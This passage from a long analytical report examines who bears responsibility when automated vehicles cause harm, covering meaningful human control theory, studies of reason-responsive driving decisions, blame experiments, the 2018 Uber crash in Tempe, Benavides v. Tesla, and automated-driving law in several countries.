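2. When a learning system causes harm, there may be nobody who had both control and foresight.
3. The system itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. So some harms have no responsible person.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The second premise is plausible because learned driving policies are unpredictable. But a gap can also arise without machine learning, because control and foresight may belong to different people. An engineer may know that the software misjudges cyclists at dusk but have no say over the fleet's hours, while the manager who sets the hours does not know about the problem.

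*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) summarises a classification by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci that includes three problems besides having no one to blame. People may be unable to explain to one another why a system they work on behaved as it did. A public agency may be unable to explain its decisions to citizens. Designers or users may not recognise their duties towards the people a system could hurt, or may lack the means or motivation to fulfil them. If a court found someone to punish for the robotaxi's crash, that would deal with blame but could leave the other three problems unsolved.

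| Reply | What its supporters reject | What they hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | that learning systems must leave everyone without control and foresight | people can control a system without steering it, if designers build it for that |
| No gap | that nobody had control and foresight | whoever released the system controlled the release and could foresee the risk |
| Shared responsibility | that each person must pass the test of responsibility alone | responsibility arises among people and machines that act together |
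| Acceptable gap | none of the premises | a harm without a culprit is sometimes tolerable |

### Control without steering

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, though it still has no universally accepted definition. For cars, researchers usually use the version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018.

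They built on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons. She can be responsible even if she could not have brought about a different outcome. Fischer and Ravizza's example is a learner who turns right in a driving-school car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have steered the car to the right himself. She could not have changed where the car went, but she still guided it through the turn.

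Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person to a whole system of people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, set out the two conditions that such a system has to meet:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs it or interacts with it and who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. She knows what the system can do, and knows that others may hold her to account for what it does.

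They explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature, whatever the humidity, so it tracks temperature alone. A car's responses can be tested the same way, by changing one circumstance at a time. If the reason for driving slowly near a school is that children may run into the road, the car should also slow down for children leaving a football pitch. If it slows down only at the school sign, it is tracking the sign rather than the reason.

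Neither condition requires a hand on the wheel, so a driverless car can count as controlled. A robotaxi could satisfy both if it yields to pedestrians whenever there is good reason to, and if a competent person approved its release knowing the car's limits and her own part in it. A supervised car could fail both even while its driver holds the wheel. Calvert and colleagues therefore describe meaningful human control as a philosophy of control, not an operational theory of how to steer a machine.

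Critics may object that this stretches the word "control" too far. If a car responded well to every good reason but nobody could stop it or change its software, most people would call it well behaved rather than controlled. Defenders can reply that circumstances and values change, so a system that nobody can revise will eventually stop tracking the right reasons. This reply answers the objection well when it comes to revising the rules. It is weaker on intervening in single decisions, because neither condition requires that anyone be able to do so.

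Meaningful human control therefore differs from decision sovereignty. A manufacturer might have all four powers over its cars and use them against the interests of everyone else on the road. It would have a great deal of decision sovereignty, but its cars would fail the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

### A supervised car and a robotaxi

A supervised car tracks some of its driver's reasons very well. If she brakes because she has seen a child, the car slows immediately. But in the Delft simulator, the software steered towards a motorcyclist and so did not respond to the most important reason in the scene. The driver and the software together responded to it only if the driver noticed in time, so tracking in a supervised car is only as reliable as the driver's attention.

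Tracing is harder to satisfy. The driver may accept that a crash would be her fault, as many Tesla drivers did in interviews, but she seldom knows where the software is likely to fail. Eleven Dutch driving examiners said in a focus group that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for ensuring that drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars. The engineers understand the software much better, but may regard a crash as the driver's responsibility. Calvert and colleagues warn that the law and the manufacturer can give a driver a responsibility that she could not reasonably fulfil. They cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from the automation.

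The San Francisco blackout shows how a robotaxi can stop tracking a reason while still following the rule that engineers derived from it. The confirmation checks served safety until the waiting cars obstructed emergency crews. After that, clearing the road would have been safer, but the cars kept waiting. A firefighter waving traffic away has a very strong reason for redirecting a car, and a robotaxi that cannot read his gestures fails to track that reason, even if it drives smoothly.

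Calvert and colleagues accept that the person who understands the system, as the tracing condition requires, could be a designer or a control-centre employee. A remote assistant is a poor candidate for decisions that she never saw. The manager who approves the software and the staffing is a better one, provided she has studied the test results and knows that she will be held responsible. If she signs off without reading the results, the tracing condition is not met. She should still be blamed, because she had a duty to find out and because a company could otherwise protect its managers by keeping them ignorant.

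### Turning the theory into requirements

Between 2017 and 2021, engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology tried to make the two conditions usable for automated driving. For tracing, they score everyone involved with a car from 0 to 5 on four aspects: how much operational control people exert, how far they are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. For each aspect, only the highest score that anyone achieves counts. The final result is the lowest of these four highest scores:

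score = minⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the score of person i on aspect j. A car that could drive either manually or in automated mode scored 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but 2 for each kind of understanding, so its result was 2 out of 5.

The method usefully shows that the weakness lies in what people know, but it can be too generous. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the software and 1 for accepting moral responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The car does well because the highest score on each aspect is 5, but tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and here nobody does. A stricter method would take each person's lower score and use the highest of those, which here is 1.

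The Delft researchers also simulated a car that gradually learned to overtake a cyclist while balancing road safety against arriving on time. The simulation showed that engineers can express some human reasons as equations. The researchers acknowledged that other influences, such as changing social values, have no workable mathematical description yet, and that their evidence came mostly from desk research and simulation.

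Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a more practical approach and propose four properties that designers can work towards.

| Property | What it could mean for a car |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays inside it | a robotaxi keeps out of an emergency scene that it could technically drive through |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's limits | the driver and the software never each assume that the other is steering |
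| The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system | a warning comes early enough for the driver to act on it |
| The software's actions have explicit links to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | an investigator can find out who approved the threshold for crossing a junction |

The moral operational design domain covers where a function ought to work, while the usual one covers only where it can. A hammer can work as a weapon, for example, but that use is not therefore acceptable. George and colleagues expect a car that leaves this moral domain to transfer control and responsibility properly to a person. In a supervised car, that person may have stopped paying attention half an hour earlier. The third property is meant to guard against such a handover by adopting the familiar rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should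 not exceed ability.

The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and after any outcome, others should be able to identify the decisions that led to it. A company can record who approved a software release, but it would find it much harder to establish which of a million training recordings led the car to pass cyclists too closely, and who chose them.

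Researchers from several disciplines developed these properties through discussion and illustrated them with two scenarios, one about a car and one about hiring software. They did not test whether systems with the four properties leave fewer gaps. They also expect the boundaries of the moral domain to remain unclear, because people disagree about moral reasons and nobody can measure all of them. They therefore want people, not the software, to decide when a system may depart from its domain.

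### When driver, cyclist and public disagree

Tracking requires a car to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The theory's most serious difficulty is that it does not specify who these people are. Almost any car responds to somebody's reasons, so a manufacturer could claim to meet the requirement by choosing the relevant people afterwards.

The standard example comes from a video of a Tesla using the company's supervised driving software. The car stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, although the opposite lane was empty. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance and probably no car behind her, and the authority that painted the lines wants drivers to stay in their lane.

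For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, comfort and local custom. They then showed the experts an edited clip of the cyclist and asked what would happen next and why.

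The 18 experts were asked to predict what the car would do, and only some also said what it should do. Those who predicted that it would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic rules and safety. The study identifies six who argued that it should overtake. They gave a wider range of reasons, including safety, the cyclist's stress, frustrated passengers and emissions. Only one expert, the only one with a legal background, said that the car should stay behind.

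Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priority from these answers. Safety always comes first, followed by efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Obeying traffic law is the default, with narrow exceptions when it defeats more important aims. This order gives limited guidance because the experts disagreed about whether it was safer to stay behind or overtake. The interviewers also asked whether the passenger's, the cyclist's or the policymaker's intentions should matter most. The published analysis leaves out the answers, which would have been the most useful evidence on this objection.

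Some of the same researchers have developed a way to make such disagreements explicit. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, give each possible path T the score

S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(T).

Sᵢ(T) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the path satisfies person i, and wᵢ is the weight of that person's reasons. The factor B(w) is 1 if all weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0. The policymaker's score depends on keeping to the lane, the driver's on the time spent behind the cyclist, and the cyclist's on the distance to the car and how long it follows her. In a simulation with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h and no oncoming traffic, the researchers compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, overtaking at a small distance scored highest and staying behind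 scored lowest.

Small changes in the weights changed which path won. In an invented example, a close pass scores 0.9 for the policymaker, 1 for the driver and 0.5 for the cyclist, while a wide pass scores 0.6, 1 and 0.75. With equal weights, the close pass wins by 0.80 to 0.78. If the cyclist's weight rises to 0.4 and the other two fall to 0.3, the wide pass wins by 0.78 to 0.77. Suryana and colleagues do not recommend any weights and say that their method reveals tensions without endorsing the winning path.

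The factor B(w) is supposed to discourage designers from ignoring anyone, but it cannot change which path wins, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. If designers gave the cyclist a weight of 1%, every score would drop, and the car would still choose as if she hardly mattered. A regulator could treat a low B(w) as a warning sign. Ruling out any path that passes too close to the cyclist, and scoring only the remaining ones, would protect her better. This would also fit the experts' view that safety should not be traded for better lane-keeping.

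Defenders of tracking have two reasonable replies to the wider objection. The first is that a reason, in their sense, is a consideration that justifies an action, so a wish alone is not enough. The passenger's hurry explains why he wants to overtake, but it may not justify frightening the cyclist. The second is that a theory of control should not try to settle every moral dispute, and that societies have to decide whose reasons count. Both replies mean that an engineer cannot certify a car as meaningfully controlled until someone with the authority has decided whose reasons count.

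Under one workable division, public rules would determine the minimum distance and whether a car may ever cross a solid line, and the passenger would choose only among the remaining options. Germany's requirement that a technical supervisor approve any rule-breaking manoeuvre already partly follows this division. The cyclist depends on such rules more than anyone, since she has no pedal, app or setting through which her reasons could affect what the car does.

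### Measuring whether software responds to reasons

Once people have settled which reasons count, they still need to check whether the software responds to them. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) propose a test for models that take in images and text and answer in words. They show a model the scene with the cyclist, add details such as speeds and distances, and ask whether the car should overtake or stay behind. They then add the 13 kinds of reason to the instructions, along with the rule that avoiding physical harm comes first, and ask again. If the answers change, the reasons have influenced the decision itself, which nobody could establish by reading the model's explanation.

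The models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers ran each version 30 times. They first looked for the model and style of reasoning that most often matched the experts' recommendation. Using that combination, they then varied how soon an oncoming car would arrive, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, and how long the car had been following the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues report that adding the reasons significantly shifted decisions towards the experts' recommendation, but that the model was more sensitive to some circumstances than to others.

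This is a real advance on trusting explanations, but the agreement with experts is weaker evidence than the shift in decisions. The researchers chose the combination because it agreed with the experts, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. They also treated overtaking as the correct answer, saying that a clear majority of experts had recommended it, but the 2025 interview study gives no such count. Chance could also have a large effect on results from only 30 runs. If a model overtakes in half of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

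The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it because newer models were too expensive or too hard to access. None of these models was driving a car. A useful control would be to add irrelevant text of the same length to the instructions. If that also changed the decisions, the content of the reasons would matter less than it appears to.

Even a perfect result on this test would leave open whose reasons the model is responding to. The reasons reach the model through its instructions, so whoever writes the instructions chooses them. A model would look equally responsive if it responded just as readily to a text favouring the passenger over the cyclist. High responsiveness could therefore strengthen the manufacturer's power to change a car's behaviour without giving the public any say in it.

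### Responsibility across a network

Some sociologists think it is a mistake to look for a responsible individual at all. Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that people and machines produce actions jointly, and that responsibility arises in the relations between them. Their example is a boy with a washing compulsion who may try a wristband that measures signs of stress and prompts him to use what he has learned in therapy. The outcome depends on the boy, his parents, the therapists, the technicians and the device. The therapists have to rely on sensor data and barely understand how it is processed.

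The same could be said of a remote assistant who gives a robotaxi bad advice. Her answer depends on the camera images, the question the software sent and how many other cars were waiting. If the company dismisses her and changes nothing else, her replacement will probably make the same mistake. Kropp and Renner add that the less coordinated a network is, the more fragmented responsibility becomes, because its members know too little about one another. Their view has a practical advantage over a search for culprits because it directs attention to the arrangements that would have to change to prevent the next crash.

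When everybody in a network shares responsibility, nobody may end up bearing it, and the most powerful member benefits most. Kropp and Renner leave some room for an answer, because they distinguish responsibility for what should happen from accountability for what has happened, which falls on whoever must answer for it. It would help to add that each member's share should depend on how much power it has. The fleet operator can hire more assistants, redesign the question or take cars off the road, and the assistant can do none of these, so the idea of a network should not be used to excuse the operator.

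### Someone chose the risk

According to the no-gap view, Matthias and Sparrow require the wrong kind of foresight. The manager could not have known that a robotaxi would hit this cyclist at this junction. But suppose tests had suggested one serious crash for every 10 million km, and the fleet drives 50 million km a year. The expected number of serious crashes is then five a year, and if they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. She could foresee that a serious crash was almost certain, and she controlled the release. If the software was too unpredictable for anyone to estimate the risk, she could foresee that too, and she still chose to release it.

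This reply is strong and probably covers most of the cases that worry people about driverless cars. It is less convincing when many suppliers and engineers each made a small, sensible choice and nobody had reason to examine the combination. Even then, someone usually decided to sell the combined product, and that person's job includes testing it as a whole.

However, a person can be responsible for a risk without deserving blame for it. If human drivers would have caused ten serious crashes over the same distance, the manager's decision prevented five. She may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. She still owes the cyclist an explanation, but it would be harsh to call her a wrongdoer. Supporters of the no-gap view can accept this, because traffic has always produced accidents without a culprit, such as when a child runs out in front of a careful driver. They deny that software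 makes such accidents mysterious.

### Living with a gap

If some harms have no culprit, it may be wiser to accept this than to insist on finding one. Calvert and colleagues attribute to the philosopher John Danaher the view that human responsibility may not be required. One argument for this view starts with situations in which every option harms someone. If a car can no longer avoid hitting at least one of two pedestrians, whoever wrote the rule it follows will have contributed to a terrible outcome whichever option the rule selects. Blaming her would punish bad luck, and it might drive conscientious people away from the work.

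Insisting on a culprit for every crash might also lead to more crashes, by making it harder to learn from mistakes. Calvert and colleagues credit aviation's very low accident rate partly to the systematic reporting of all incidents. Engineers will probably report more of their own errors if they won't lose their jobs for it.

Calvert and colleagues reject the idea because the world does not currently work this way, least of all in traffic. That is a weak argument against a proposal to change how the world works. A better objection is that the prospect of blame gives companies a reason to be careful, and that an excuse intended for tragic choices would soon be used for ordinary negligence. A gap in blame therefore seems tolerable only if somebody still has a duty to explain the harm, compensate the victim and correct the software. The manager in the robotaxi case may not deserve blame for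 the crossing, but if she then leaves the software as it is and another car hits a cyclist at a dark junction, she will deserve blame for that collision.

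## Whom do people and courts blame after a crash?

Philosophers ask who deserves blame for a crash, but newspaper readers, prosecutors and jurors usually assign it. Experiments show how people divide blame when a human and a machine have both made a mistake, and court cases show whom the law holds responsible.

### Stories about a dead pedestrian

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans to read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. A human watching a machine resembles someone using Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse arrangement resembles automatic emergency braking.

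The stories had two plots. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

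When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study. Whether that driver was human or a machine made little difference. When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants analysed | Story | Extra points for the human |
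|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | both drivers could have saved the pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | the same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | the car kills five people when it could have killed one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375, recruited online | a missed intervention, told as a newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | the same article | 2.6 |

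The last two rows are the most informative for predicting what a jury will do. Participants read the same material, but the difference shrank from 10.7 points in the online samples to 2.6 in the representative sample. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, so the people in the online samples were probably unusual in some way. People do seem to blame the human more, but only slightly. In the representative sample, the margin of error puts the true difference between about 1 and 4 points, on a scale where the machine scored about 66.

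The third study's result is also less certain than the table suggests. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), estimated the difference at 2.3 points and, using a strict threshold, reported no effect. The published analysis leaves out participants who had rated the car's programmer.

The difference between shared and fully automated cars was larger. In the second study, participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human supervised it and 48.5 when it supervised a human, even though its mistake was just as deadly in each case. The representative survey included no fully automated car, so this result still rests on the online samples.

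Awad and Levine conclude that juries will tend to excuse manufacturers when both driver and machine err, and that national safety rules may have to make up for it. The small difference in the representative sample gives this prediction only weak support. In their first study, a machine that wrongly swerved scored about 83, while one that failed to correct a human's mistake scored about 53. This difference would give a company that worried more about blame than about harm a reason to make its software slow to intervene.

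### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

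The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | an unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | a vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | a vehicle | along the lane beside the car |
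| 3.8 to 2.7 | a vehicle and an unknown object by turns | along that lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | a bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | a bicycle | along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | an unknown object | nowhere, though she was partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | a bicycle | into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. Uber's engineers had also given the software no way to predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

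The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded during that second to alert her. Uber said it had added the delay because false detections of hazards could cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

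These design choices limited how much the car could slow down before the impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was some 22 m from the woman. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 m if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Because brakes take a moment to do so, the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. With these limits, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the one-second delay. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

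The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency brake on, varying how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These were Volvo's own simulations and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a dummy on a test track. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

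### The safety driver and her employer

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it.

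According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. That estimate seems reasonable because the car was 74 m from the point of impact when it came out of a bend and needed about 21 m to stop, which left 2.7 seconds to react.

Uber had made it easier for her to look away unnoticed. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the company's phone rule this way in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked her recordings. Uber also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

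The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor driver supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean "culprit", and here the phrase applies only to the safety driver.

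Prosecutors also treated the safety driver and Uber differently. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019, but a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

| Party | Setting limits | Intervening | Revising | Reviewing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
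| Safety driver | could leave the software switched off | wheel, pedals and a shut-off button | none | could flag odd behaviour on a tablet | conviction and probation |
| Uber | chose the routes, top speed and braking limits | only through its software and its driver | could rewrite the software | recorded every trip but rarely checked its drivers | no charges, but Arizona suspended its tests |
| Volvo | let Uber switch off its emergency brake | none while Uber's software drove | could change its own brake | had data from its own systems | no criticism in the NTSB's findings |
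| Arizona | could have required permits | none | none | had no process for checking tests | criticism from the NTSB |
| Pedestrian | none | none | none | none | death |

The only person a court punished had a strong power to intervene but almost no power to set limits, revise the software or review what happened. Uber had nearly all the power to do those three things.

### Was the safety driver a moral crumple zone?

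The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, even if the organisation did not plan this. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes.

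For the concept to fit Tempe, the safety driver must have had little control, and she must have taken blame that belonged to others.

Elish's claim about control is hard to defend for the crash itself. The driver had working brakes, a clear view and more than two seconds to react, and she was watching television against an explicit rule. Elish's defenders could cite the many vigilance studies showing that people are bad at watching reliable automation. That would be a good defence if her attention had drifted after an hour of staring at the road, but it is weaker because she had set up a phone before she left the garage. Most people could have resisted the phone, even if they could not have stayed perfectly alert.

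The claim about misplaced blame is more convincing. Replacing the safety driver would have left pedestrians in the same danger whenever another driver stopped paying attention. If Uber had kept Volvo's emergency brake working, the pedestrian would probably have survived even with an inattentive driver. Uber could have protected pedestrians from all its inattentive drivers at once, and it knew more about the risk than any of those drivers did.

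The concept of a moral crumple zone therefore describes how the punishment fell better than it describes what the safety driver did. She deserved blame, and her conviction does not show that she took Uber's share, because one person's guilt does not reduce another's. But a trial of the driver alone cannot establish Uber's responsibility, and someone who reads only about her conviction could reasonably conclude that the crash was only about a driver using her phone. An attentive driver who went to prison because she checked her mirror at the wrong moment would be a much clearer case of a moral crumple zone.

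### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the fault for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) recounts. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

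McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then sued Tesla over the car's design and the company's warnings. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Their lead lawyer also said the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*.

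Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault. He had accepted responsibility from the start, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Carscoops quotes the company as saying that car makers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers. Tesla owed compensation of $19.5 million to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

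This is close to a case in which a human supervising a machine fails to intervene, so it roughly tests the prediction that juries will excuse manufacturers. The jury did blame the driver more, and by a wider margin than the representative survey would suggest. But this driver was searching for a phone, unlike the drivers in the stories, which may explain much of the difference. The jury also made Tesla pay heavily, so it hardly excused the company. One verdict can't show what juries will generally do, especially since Carscoops notes that Tesla usually wins such cases or settles them before a verdict.

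Like the safety driver in Tempe, McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have stopped the car but took his eyes off the road. Tesla, however, had decided where Autopilot would switch on, what it was called and how closely it monitored drivers, and McGee had no say in these decisions. Dividing fault between them reflects their respective powers better than a verdict against either one alone. No formula connects the jury's figure of 33% to the four powers, and another jury could have chosen 20% or 60% on the same evidence.

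Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or grant a new trial. According to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, the company also argued that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in early August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies object that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepted this argument, a manufacturer could defend weak limits on its software by pointing out that its competitors' limits were no better. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in its brief in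 *Benavides v. Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

The punitive award greatly affects Tesla's incentives. Before the trial, the company rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. If the appeals court struck out only the punitive damages, Tesla, which was found one-third responsible for a death, would owe about $43 million. It would then have saved money by going to trial, before legal costs.

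## How does the law divide responsibility among driver, manufacturer and fleet operator?

A crash raises four legal questions: who was driving, who pays the victim, whom a court can punish, and who answers to the regulator for the vehicle. When a person drives, she is usually the answer to the first three, although her insurer pays. When software drives, each question can have a different answer. A company may have to pay for a crash it could not have prevented, and a person may be the legal driver even though the law allowed him to stop paying attention to the driving.

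### Who counts as the driver?

In Germany, a person who activates a Level 3 function and uses it to control the car remains the driver, even if he is not steering. Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the official text of the Road Traffic Act as amended to May 2026, sets this rule and lets him turn away from the traffic and the controls. He must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks him to, or when he notices, or obvious circumstances should make him notice, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. He can answer an email, for example, but he could hardly sleep. The law gives no such permission for driver assistance, and an evaluation published by the Bundestag points out that looking away while using it can still count as negligence.

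At Level 4 there is no driver. The Act divides the duties among the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. The keeper, which for a robotaxi is normally the fleet operator, must maintain the driving system and make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking, offer training to the people who run the vehicle, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the legal requirements.

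Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new role for Level 3, the "user-in-charge", who sits where he could take control but is not controlling the vehicle. He still counts as the driver for most purposes, so he must be fit to drive, but he commits no offence through the way the car drives. He loses this immunity if he does not respond to a takeover request in time. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car badly parked, or tampering with the car to run the function outside its permitted conditions. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed fleet operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

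None of this helps a driver who has to supervise the car, because the Act treats a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle with only driver assistance cannot do that.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The official text, updated to 11 June 2026, still marks the authorisation scheme and the user-in-charge's immunity as "prospective", so nobody in a British driving seat has that immunity yet. Since January 2026, the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its driving software. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, the rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but without the civil sanctions for breaking them. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*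 reports that restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving will follow on 7 January 2027. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the rest of the Act to take effect from late 2027.

California's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. In a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, the operator should be the company, because it has put the car into service with the driving software running. A passenger who taps a button to start the ride chooses when to leave.

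China regulates Levels 3 and 4 largely through pilot schemes. In November 2023, four ministries opened a national pilot for both levels, in which a manufacturer applies together with the organisation that will use the vehicles. The first Level 3 permits followed in December 2025, for a Changan model in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and a BAIC model in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both were limited to specified roads, and companies rather than private buyers were to run the cars at first. Cities have added their own rules. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, the driver is responsible for traffic offences and damage, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver. Whoever pays for the damage may then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

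### Who pays the victim?

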